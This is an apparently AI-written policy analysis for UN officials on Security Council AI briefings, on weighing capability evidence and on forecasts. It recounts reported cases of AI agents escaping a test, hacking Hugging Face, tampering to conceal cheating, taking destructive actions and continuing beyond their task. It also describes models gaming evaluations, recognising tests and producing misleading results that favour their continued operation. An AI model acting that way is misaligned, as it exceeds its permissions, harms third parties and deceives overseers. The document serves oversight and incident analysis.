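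The 2025 debate was nearly as broad. Guterres named four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, trustworthy information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. The two outside briefers then raised different concerns. Bengio said that if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. He added that scientists did not know how to build systems that would always follow instructions. Choi was more worried that the industry was relying entirely on ever larger models, which only a handful of companies can afford. She wanted research into smaller systems that learn from less data, and said that leading models perform worse in many languages other than English.

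France's meeting a year later was narrower. Security Council Report judged it to be the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The official title had hardly changed, but the guest list had. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, and France invited the heads of both companies.

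Bengio's two speeches show the shift. Both cover misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In 2025 he presented loss of control as something to plan for even if it was unlikely, and asked for more safety research, ways to verify international agreements, and "red lines" that no developer may cross. In 2026 he talked about things AI agents had already done, called the dangers "real and imminent", and wanted governments to license frontier AI.

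A Council president chose the subject each time, so the choice doesn't show that the whole Council has moved on to frontier safety. The next president to choose AI may prefer to focus on autonomous weapons or disinformation.

### What the four briefers said on 23 September 2026

Several outlets expected Chinese companies to speak as well. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would speak. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) named Moonshot as well. But the day before the meeting, a French official listed only four briefers, according to *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the meeting, names the same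 four. The agency would be very unlikely to leave out two Chinese companies if they had spoken. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have attended without speaking. The company executives who briefed the Council all ran American firms.

Bengio spoke first. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that agents built by leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution, and excuse themselves by saying they are locked in a race. He rejected that excuse: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke next.

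He asked that developers be required to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it. He said they should also report all security incidents, hold a licence and carry liability insurance, as companies do in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He also asked states to agree on a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

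Altman, the only executive in the chamber, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Bengio's demand is similar, but he wants independent experts to judge the evidence, while in Xinhua's account Altman does not say who should judge it. Altman asked states for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He said that the most important decisions should not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow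 More Powerful* (2026).

Amodei spoke by video link. He began with a benefit, a molecular machine Anthropic had announced that might be a new way of editing genes. He then named two main risks: that someone uses AI to develop biological weapons, and that capabilities grow faster than developers' ability to control them. He proposed that states start with narrow agreements every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed that they build evaluation and verification systems, so they can assess frontier models themselves and check that others keep their promises. Last, he called for common standards for testing models and a system for notifying states of incidents that matter for global security.

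It is sensible to start with what everyone can accept when states distrust each other. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any means, so a ban on using AI to develop them would add something only if it went further, for example by requiring developers to guard their models against terrorists. The verification proposal is more ambitious and much harder to carry out, because a state would have to let outsiders examine its most valuable technology.

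Delangue, who also spoke by video, had the most direct experience of the problem. "We were attacked by AI," he told the Council. He said he had also used AI to defend his company, choosing a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. He wanted stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, and suggested requiring developers to share full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an AI agent did.

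All four wanted some form of incident reporting, which was their most concrete point of agreement, but they differed over how much to report. Bengio's version covers every security incident, Amodei's covers only those significant to global security, and Delangue would release the complete logs. Governments would hear about a handful of cases a year or a great many, depending on the version. All four also worried about power concentrating among too few people, though Bengio wanted a global say over how the technology develops and Delangue wanted more people to have the technology itself.

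Delangue disagreed with the others about the remedy. He worried less about powerful AI itself than about its "asymmetry", where attackers have it but defenders don't, or a few companies or countries have it but everyone else doesn't. He therefore called for more open-source AI and said companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely behind closed doors. He also objected to fear-based stories about AI, to science-fiction imagery and to language that treats AI systems like people, and said such stories should not drive decisions.

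His own case supports part of this, because a safety restriction that stops a model from discussing an attack can also stop the victim from analysing it. But one incident can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, since criminals benefit from missing restrictions just as much. His complaint about language is partly fair, since Bengio did say that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". Officials still need to know what the agents did, though, and a briefer can describe a break-in without deciding whether the software meant harm.

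### What companies know and what they want

People from AI companies briefed the Council in 2023, 2024 and 2026, so executives are not new there. The main reason to invite executives such as Altman and Amodei is that they know about systems nobody outside their companies has examined, and what their companies plan to release in the next six months. An academic works mostly from published research, and an ambassador has whatever the foreign ministry can find out.

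A briefer's inside knowledge helps the Council only if the briefer shares it. According to press accounts of their speeches, neither Altman nor Amodei told the Council anything about the abilities of a model still in development, except perhaps in Amodei's gene-editing example. That example was also good publicity for Anthropic, and no one in the chamber could check it. Ministers could have read most of the rest in the two companies' published policy papers. A chair who invites an executive for inside knowledge should ask specific questions beforehand, probably in private.

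Some people also suspect that the warnings are marketing. Investors may like to hear a chief executive call a product powerful, even dangerously so, and a rich company can find strict rules easier to meet than a small rival does. Bengio raised this suspicion himself, telling the Council that he understood the distrust but that the behaviour he had described was "well documented and validated by many independent experts".

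He has the stronger argument about whether the events took place. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the July attack, and a company has little reason to promote whoever broke into its systems. But a true warning can also be good for business. His reply about past events does not show that the same behaviour will grow into a threat to humanity, which Bengio himself called uncertain and debated, or that the rules companies ask for are the right ones.

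Officials can ask what each proposal would cost the person who makes it. Common testing standards would cost a large developer fairly little, because it already runs many of the tests. Licences and compulsory insurance would cost far more, and they appear in Bengio's speech but not in press accounts of Altman's or Amodei's. Delangue's proposal to publish agent traces would be expensive for companies that keep their models closed, while more open-source AI would suit Hugging Face, whose business depends on it. These interests don't make a proposal wrong, but they can help an official decide which proposals need a second opinion from someone with no stake in the market.

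### Scientists, government testers and the countries left out

Independent scientists have interests too, though seldom such large ones. Bengio co-founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and in 2026 he asked the Council for international work on "safe by design" AI. He had told the Council about LawZero the year before. He also co-chairs the UN Panel, whose reports must inform policy without prescribing it, and he asked the Council for licensing and insurance. The rule covers only the reports, so members can speak for themselves, but a delegate could easily think that the Panel recommends licensing. A meeting's chair can prevent this by asking briefers to say which statements come from an assessment and which are their own.

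Scientists also make mistakes, and the Council has no routine for catching them. In 2025 Bengio said OpenAI had concluded in a new study that hallucinations, the false statements AI models present as fact, are unavoidable with currently known designs. When OpenAI announced the study, it had called it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when unsure. Bengio's reading is defensible as a description of how companies trained models at the time, but an ambassador listening to him would not have known that OpenAI disagreed.

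An executive's error is at least as hard to catch as a scientist's, and the executive has more reason to make one. Council briefers do not testify under oath, and no Council rule requires them to declare their interests, submit evidence or correct the record later. A scientist who misleads the Council may lose standing among colleagues, while an executive answers mainly to a board and investors, who may not mind an exaggeration that helps the company. Asking every briefer for a short text with references a few days before the meeting would give national experts time to check the main claims.

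No government testing institute has supplied a briefer for any of the four meetings. This is strange, because some of these institutes examine frontier models before release and have nothing to sell. Their findings reach the Council indirectly. The UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025) records that Britain's speaker mentioned the country's AI Security Institute in a national statement in September 2025. Other members therefore heard about the institute's work from a state with its own position to defend. Inviting a tester as a briefer would only partly solve this problem. China or Russia might treat a British official's results as a British argument, and the institute's dependence on companies for access could make its speaker cautious. The international network of testing institutes could reduce the suspicion of national bias by nominating one speaker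 for all ten members, though neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

These choices of briefer serve poorer countries worst. Nine people from outside the UN have briefed the Council at its four formal meetings on AI. Seven worked for American companies or universities, one for a Canadian university and one for a Chinese academy. Choi and Delangue both spoke about countries that lack access to advanced AI, but Choi works at Stanford and Delangue at an American company. A briefer from a Kenyan hospital or an Indonesian bank regulator would know nothing about unreleased models, but could describe problems that people who work in San Francisco rarely see, such as a model failing in a local language or a cyberattack hitting an institution with two security staff.

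The format made this worse in 2026. Any developing country could ask to speak in South Korea's open debate, but in France's briefing the 178 states outside the Council would normally have had no turn, so they depended on the choice of guests to get their concerns heard. A president needs to choose briefers more carefully when fewer states may speak.

### Recurring briefings as a remedy

The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, thinks the trouble goes deeper than any one guest list. Its paper carries the subtitle "Aware but Unwired": the Council knows that AI matters for peace and security, but has no regular means of acting on that knowledge. The first of the five gaps it identifies is that the Council "lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI-related risks". The others are that:

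- the Council does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries;
- its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI;
- it has done little to work out when AI could amount to a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the finding it needs before it can impose sanctions or authorise force;
- it makes less use of AI in its own work than the rest of the UN does.

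The Council heard about AI at irregular intervals, when its president happened to be interested, and what it heard depended on whom that president knew or admired. Seventeen months passed between the British and American meetings, nine between the American and South Korean, and twelve between the South Korean and French. Meanwhile the General Assembly has set up a scientific panel and recurring talks on military AI, but the Center finds that the Council has no systematic way to draw on either.

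As a modest remedy, the Center proposes adapting tools the Council already has, beginning with recurring briefings, because a new Council body or a permanent agenda item for AI would need more agreement among the five permanent members than now exists. Any month's president can schedule a briefing under the existing rules. Regular briefings would also let briefers report what had changed since the last meeting instead of introducing the subject each time. Members could ask what became of an earlier prediction, which would give briefers a reason to be careful that they now lack.

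Regular meetings may still end up covering only the least contentious subjects. The Center itself says that the Council mostly lacks political will rather than mechanisms, and that permanent members developing military AI will resist attempts to regulate it. Far fewer governments object to using AI for mediation and peacekeeping. The private dialogue of 2 September 2026 was on that kind of subject, and a series of briefings could easily cover little besides helpful uses of AI.

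The Center also sees value in Council debates that end without a decision. It argues that when states keep repeating an idea such as "meaningful human control", they gradually help to form customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding. That may happen over many years, but repeating a phrase is weak evidence that a state accepts a duty, and what briefers say does not count towards custom at all. Altman, for example, called for meaningful human control of advanced AI, according to Xinhua, but his words create no obligation unless governments take them up.

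A regular schedule also leaves open who should speak. The UN Panel is the obvious standing briefer, since its co-chairs already report to the General Assembly, but its mandate excludes military matters, which are a large part of the Council's business. A fairly robust arrangement would include someone from the Panel, someone who tests AI models for a government, and someone from a country with no frontier developer, plus a company when its systems are the subject. Council presidents would have to give up some of their freedom to choose briefers, though, and a famous chief executive draws more ministers and cameras to a signature event than an unknown tester does.

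## Gathering and weighing evidence on current capabilities

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. An official who hears this from a scientist or executive at a meeting and wants to act on it also needs to know which tasks the testers chose, how often the agents succeeded and who ran the test.

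Evidence about current capabilities comes from tests, companies' own reports, outside investigations, incidents and usage figures. All of them can mislead, sometimes by overstating capabilities and sometimes by understating them.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed method for marking the answers. A developer or an outside group runs a model through it and publishes the share it got right. Because every model faces the same tasks, benchmarks are good for comparing models, but they are much worse at showing what a model would do in a tax office or a power station. Bengio and colleagues call capabilities "jagged", noting that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions yet still had trouble counting objects in a picture.

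Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to tell them apart, and progress can seem to have stopped. Published tasks spread across the internet, where models can pick up the answers in training or, if they have internet access, look them up during the test.

Faulty tasks are harder for an outsider to spot. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, requires an agent to attack a piece of software through one particular flaw. The benchmark's makers estimate that such an attack is impossible for 30 to 40% of the target programs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If the makers are right, a flawless and honest agent would score between 60% and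 70%, but an official who saw a score of 65% would probably take it for a middling result.

Cheating pushes scores the other way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident, none of the company's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. The other 700, or 78%, had therefore been answered correctly at least once, which is more than the makers' estimate allows. Either the estimate is too high or some of the answers came by a route that the makers meant to exclude. The second explanation is quite possible, because OpenAI's marking software did not check how an agent had got its answer.

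A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability in time, a unit that officials already understand. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the agent completes at a chosen success rate, often 50% or 80%. To estimate it, evaluators time skilled people on tasks of many lengths and run the agent on the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length and find the length at which the curve reaches the chosen rate.

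An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Suppose an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then *h* / (*h* + *t*), where *h* is the two-hour horizon. On half-hour tasks, that is 80%. One briefer could truthfully tell a meeting that this agent handles two hours of work, and another that it handles half an hour. At 99% reliability, which a hospital might want, the horizon is a little over one minute.

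An agent's time horizon describes how long tasks take people, and is easily misread as the time the agent itself takes, which may be much shorter. The tasks come mostly from software, where a computer can mark the result, so a long horizon there is weak evidence of ability in legal work or nursing. Long tasks are also expensive to time, so the estimates for the best agents rest on the fewest tasks.

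### Tests by governments and outside evaluators

A government testing institute can go beyond public benchmarks, because a developer may give it a model before release and switch off some safeguards for the test. The result shows roughly the most the model can do. A security ministry needs to know this because someone might steal the model or get round its safeguards, but the result overstates what an ordinary customer can get. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym runs, and found that this tendency could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and controls of the ordinary ChatGPT product. A briefing that cites a test, such as the British institute's 2026 cyber tests, should therefore give the test conditions in the same sentence as the result.

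Some models can also tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that both this and exploiting loopholes in evaluations became more common in 2025, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its preliminary report that leading systems are getting better at producing misleading results that would favour their continued operation. A reassuring result may therefore mean either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that it didn't show the ability during the test.

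Testers can partly get round this by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. In the July runs, OpenAI's agents wrote at length about how the marking software might work. Many already had the right answer but wrongly assumed that the software would reject it because of how they had obtained it. According to OpenAI, some kept attacking Hugging Face for days as a result. Testers could not have learned this from a score alone, so institutes should ask for these records when they negotiate access.

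Outside evaluators don't share the company's stake in the answer, but they need its permission to investigate. METR has been unusually open about the terms. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI after planning for two. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It writes that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

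The team also had to work through about 1,300 logs, most of them far too long to read in full, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time, and often described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. METR found no case of lying but is not confident that it would have noticed one. For later investigations, it wants to be able to run every model involved, read complete logs, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

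### What companies publish about themselves

A company usually publishes a report with each major model, giving its test results, the safeguards it has added and its own judgement of the risks. Much of this information can come only from the company. Even an accurate report can mislead, because the company chooses which tests to include, under what conditions to run them and which rivals to compare itself with.

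The July incident shows how much disclosure can change in a few weeks. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. Three days later Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said that the company "should share far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published the full technical account on 26 August, including embarrassing material such as warning signs that it had missed in May. It may have planned to publish the account anyway. Someone writing a briefing in early August would have had only the earlier, less detailed disclosures.

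Companies also publish plans. In 2025, twelve issued or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which describes how they intend to manage the risks of more capable models. These frameworks are evidence only of what a company intends to do. OpenAI had invested heavily in monitoring its models' chains of thought. Its monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they were not running on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

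### Incident reports and usage figures

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or acted against its instructions. A confirmed incident proves that a system has done something outside a test designed to provoke it, so it sets a minimum for what AI systems can do. It doesn't show how often such events happen, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

Counting incidents doesn't solve this. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, records the whole Hugging Face affair as one entry, number 1604, dated 11 July, with 12 reports attached. A chart of incidents per year would give it the same weight as a single dangerous answer from a chatbot. Counting the attached reports instead would largely measure press interest, and some of them are the companies' own statements.

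Usage figures come mostly from companies and surveys. They show how far AI has spread, which many finance and education ministers care about more than what the best model can do. In February Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and in July the UN Panel put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. Some of the difference is surely growth, but the two figures don't count the same thing, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless number. Company counts can also include the same person several times and miss people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

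Coverage is poorest where adoption is lowest. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, while Bengio and colleagues think the rate is "likely" below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Any briefing for those regions should keep the word "likely". Usage also doesn't measure quality. For example, the UN Panel cites a report that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, but that figure doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

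### How much of the evidence comes from companies

An assessment by independent scientists can still depend heavily on company data. The 2026 Safety Report lists seven key developments since the previous edition, and counting whom it credits for the evidence gives a rough idea of this dependence. Three developments rest on evidence credited to companies: their decisions to add safeguards against biological misuse after testing, their analyses of cyberattacks and their published safety frameworks. The other four name no source, and none of the seven credits a government institute, a university or an independent evaluator.

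That count covers a one-page summary, and the chapters behind it give references, but many officials will read only the summary. The UN Panel's executive summary is even less helpful. It attributes the doubling of task lengths to "one study" and the distribution of computing power to "recent estimates", and does not name the source of any figure.

A secretariat could sort the references in each capability chapter by source, with separate classes for companies, universities, government bodies, independent evaluators and mixed teams. It should sort by who produced the data, because sorting by publisher would count METR's report on the July incident as independent, although nearly all the logs came from OpenAI. Two people should sort the same sample separately and publish how often they disagreed.

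### The Hugging Face incident in four accounts

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. The company had logged more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no tampering with the public models on its site. It didn't know which AI model was behind the attack, and had reported the case to law enforcement.

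OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It began investigating after a security alert on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

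Hugging Face counted 17,613 agent actions from 9 to 13 July in its technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. The count includes only actions that Hugging Face could recover, and some took place on another company's computers before the agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on the duration to about four and a half days in all, including two and a half inside its own systems.

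Details like these quickly get distorted in retelling. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* placed the two and a half days of activity before the attack and described the two models involved as two agents. A month later, METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, out of roughly 1,200 that had exchanged messages without permission. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported the new number but gave the six days over which METR tracked the agents' messages as the length of the attack. METR dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July.

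OpenAI's own account goes back further, to 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for other agents that were supposed to be isolated from it. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet without permission. A team inside the company noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July. A briefing therefore has to specify which event it counts as the start of the incident, since the date could be in May or on 8, 9 or 11 July.

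#### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and METR don't quite agree about what drove the attack. OpenAI names the agents' attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted information about how the marking software worked and were much less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI also describes agents seeking that information, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. It still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would help against agents looking for solutions but do little about agents trying to learn how the marking software works.

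The accounts also give different impressions of how careful the agents were. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent only simulated the result whenever it gave the company's cloud service a destructive command. That is reassuring, but it covers only one type of command. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive actions to stop others from transferring private data. It would therefore be too strong for a briefing to say that the agents avoided doing damage.

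The companies' records support each other on the main facts. Hugging Face reconstructed the break-in from its own logs before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI's records, from the other side of the break-in, give the same date for the entry into Hugging Face's systems. METR provided an outside reading of OpenAI's records but added no records of its own.

#### What the UN Panel added

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so it can't count as a fourth confirmation. Instead, the Panel interprets the existing evidence, explaining how training can produce agents that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, which researchers call misalignment. The brief gives no probability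 or date for a severe loss of control, and it reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any.

The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), makes stronger claims than the Panel's brief. It says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but the "more insidious and grave concern" is that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. It adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident, in which the company had left several of its usual safeguards off, is weak evidence for that last claim, so an official quoting the Panel should quote the brief.

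Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects corporate liability. OpenAI's findings give them some support. It ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Better oversight would have caught the behaviour, but it would not have explained why the agents acted as they did. They had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and hundreds went well beyond that. Some acknowledged in writing that they were outside their task and carried on, while others refused to take part. A regulator needs to know about both the oversight failure and the agents' failure to follow instructions, and a briefing that mentions only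 one favours one side in the argument over who should pay for the remedy.

The table gives the main claims in the form a briefing could use.

| Claim | Basis | How to state it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 | Separate records of both companies | As fact |
| No person directed the individual steps | Both companies; METR's reading of the logs | As fact, adding that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test with reduced safeguards |
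| The agents took about 17,600 actions over five calendar days | Hugging Face's recovered logs | As fact, adding "recorded" and that most failed |
| About 700 agents took part | METR, from OpenAI's data | As METR's estimate |
| Agents tried to conceal what they were doing | METR, which found small-scale tampering in about 7% of logs | As METR's finding, with the scale |
| Current monitoring would have caught the activity in time | OpenAI alone | As the company's claim |
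| More capable agents will escape human control | An inference from this and other research | As a possible future, apart from the findings |

### What never reaches an open briefing

METR attributes about 95% of the agents it studied to a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, so a ministry could have tested every AI product on sale that month and learned nothing about it. The public heard of the model because its agents had broken into another company. METR's public report leaves out details of how OpenAI trained and used the model. OpenAI allowed the report to include only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

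Developers give American and British authorities early access to some models. Officials often can't share what they learn this way, because it is a trade secret or would help an attacker. An American or British delegate at an open meeting may therefore know of results that a Kenyan colleague doesn't know to ask about.

If an unreleased model found a weakness in encryption that banks everywhere rely on, its developer would have good reason to tell one or two governments first and withhold the details from everyone else. Publishing them could help attackers before anyone had replaced the affected systems. Other governments would learn, at most, that a problem existed, and would not know which of their own systems to fix first.

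A briefer can't use secret results but can say that they exist and who holds them. It may also help to ask a government with early access whether anything in a draft sentence is wrong. This gives that government some influence over the text, so the briefer should publicly disclose the exchange.

### Grading a capability claim

A small team can do the following in an afternoon for most claims:

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the system, the task, the success rate and the date of the test. If nobody can fill in one of these, say so in the briefing or drop the claim.
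2. Trace it to whoever produced the data. Several documents that draw on one company's logs count as one source.
3. Record the conditions: whether safeguards were on, which tools the system had, how many attempts it got, and whether the testers looked for cheating or signs that the model recognised the test.
4. Find out what the producer gains if people believe the claim, and who could remove material before publication.
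5. Give it a grade. A claim is *established* if separately held records agree or anyone can check the result, and *supported* if an outsider has examined the raw data behind it. It is *reported* if it rests on the producer's word, in which case the briefing names the producer. Anything about what future systems will do is *projected* and belongs in a different part of the text.
6. Check it again in the last days before the meeting. A briefer who had graded the number of agents in the July attack at the end of that month, and never returned to it, would have told ministers in September that there were two.

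## Projecting future capabilities and keeping the account current

Governments usually meet to plan for the next few years, so they need to know where AI capabilities are heading as well as what AI can do now. Briefers describe the future by extending a trend, setting out scenarios or collecting forecasts from experts. The chapter on capabilities by 2030 in the second International AI Safety Report uses all three methods, and enough has happened since the report's publication in February 2026 to check part of the chapter.

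### Extending a trend

The simplest projection assumes that a recent growth rate will continue. Bengio and colleagues do this for training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. They project 125-fold growth by 2030 in their chapter's opening summary, but about 3,000-fold growth in the main text. Both numbers fit fivefold annual growth, which gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five. The writers probably just counted from different years, but a minister who saw both numbers would reasonably think that experts disagreed by a factor of 25 unless each projection gave its start date as well as its end date.

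More compute doesn't reliably make AI systems more useful. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between compute and a model's results on technical measures, but these describe past data and may not hold at larger scales. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. Some abilities also appear suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

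Bengio and colleagues therefore also extend a trend in capability itself, the time horizon of AI agents, meaning the length of software tasks they can complete with 80% success. They estimate that it is about 30 minutes and has doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If this continues, agents could complete projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and days by the end of the decade. They add that many professions would probably need more than 80% reliability, and that the test tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as incomplete information.

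The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the starting point is half an hour in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 58 hours of work in February 2030, or a little over seven working days. A four-month doubling time, the faster of the rates that the UN Panel cites, gives 2,048 hours, or roughly a full working year. A briefer who shows only one of these curves chooses the doubling time, the most important assumption, for the audience.

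### The OECD's four scenarios

A scenario describes a possible future and how the world might get there, without predicting that it will happen. The OECD drew up four scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress stalls** | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Larger training runs stop paying off, investment falls or computing resources run short | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 |
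| **Progress slows** | Useful assistants that can operate a computer and remember what matters, but struggle to learn new skills | Existing methods keep improving, but reasoning carries over to new fields less well than developers hoped | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| **Progress continues** | Expert collaborators that do many professional tasks that might take a person a month, with only high-level directions | Compute and data keep growing, and developers overcome limits such as learning on the job | Computing power on chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades |
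| **Progress accelerates** | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, though robots mostly still lag behind | Breakthroughs in algorithms, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible, give none a probability and find little consensus among experts on which is most likely. This is honest, and it helps with planning because a labour ministry can ask whether its retraining scheme would make sense in each one. But delegates can pick whichever scenario suits the policy they already wanted. Without probabilities, some readers will assume the four are equally likely, and others will settle on the middle two because they look moderate.

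Scenarios are easier to use when someone keeps checking them against events. In the stalling scenario, gains level off after 2025 at tasks that take a person hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) relayed a report by The Information that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Progress on technical tasks has already passed the level in the scenario, although a stall could still come later, at a higher level.

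A working month is about four times as long as a working week, or two doublings. At the pace Faisal gives, one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, well before the OECD's date for "progress continues". But that scenario also covers many professions and includes dealing with people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that none met its standard for an employee. The measured task length may therefore match that scenario years before the rest of its description comes true.

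### Expert forecasts, and some that have come due

Forecasts supply the probabilities that the scenarios lack. Bengio and colleagues cite the Forecasting Research Institute, whose experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The institute's median forecast is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The experts also expected self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030, partly because of regulation and cultural resistance. A briefer who repeats the FrontierMath forecast should find out whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year, because AI capabilities can change a lot in a year.

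A separate pilot study asked whether AI progress that took six years, from 2018 to 2024, could soon take only two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, who are skilled at prediction in general, gave it 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

This is the chapter's clearest account of disagreement, because it shows which groups differ and by how much. A single average of the two groups would have hidden the difference. Elsewhere the chapter often uses the phrase "experts disagree", which could mean an even split or a few dissenters.

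A heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 has since provided some evidence on that question. It suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A doubling at one company doesn't settle the question, since the forecasters had considered a tripling across the whole field, but it does make the superforecasters' 8% look rather low.

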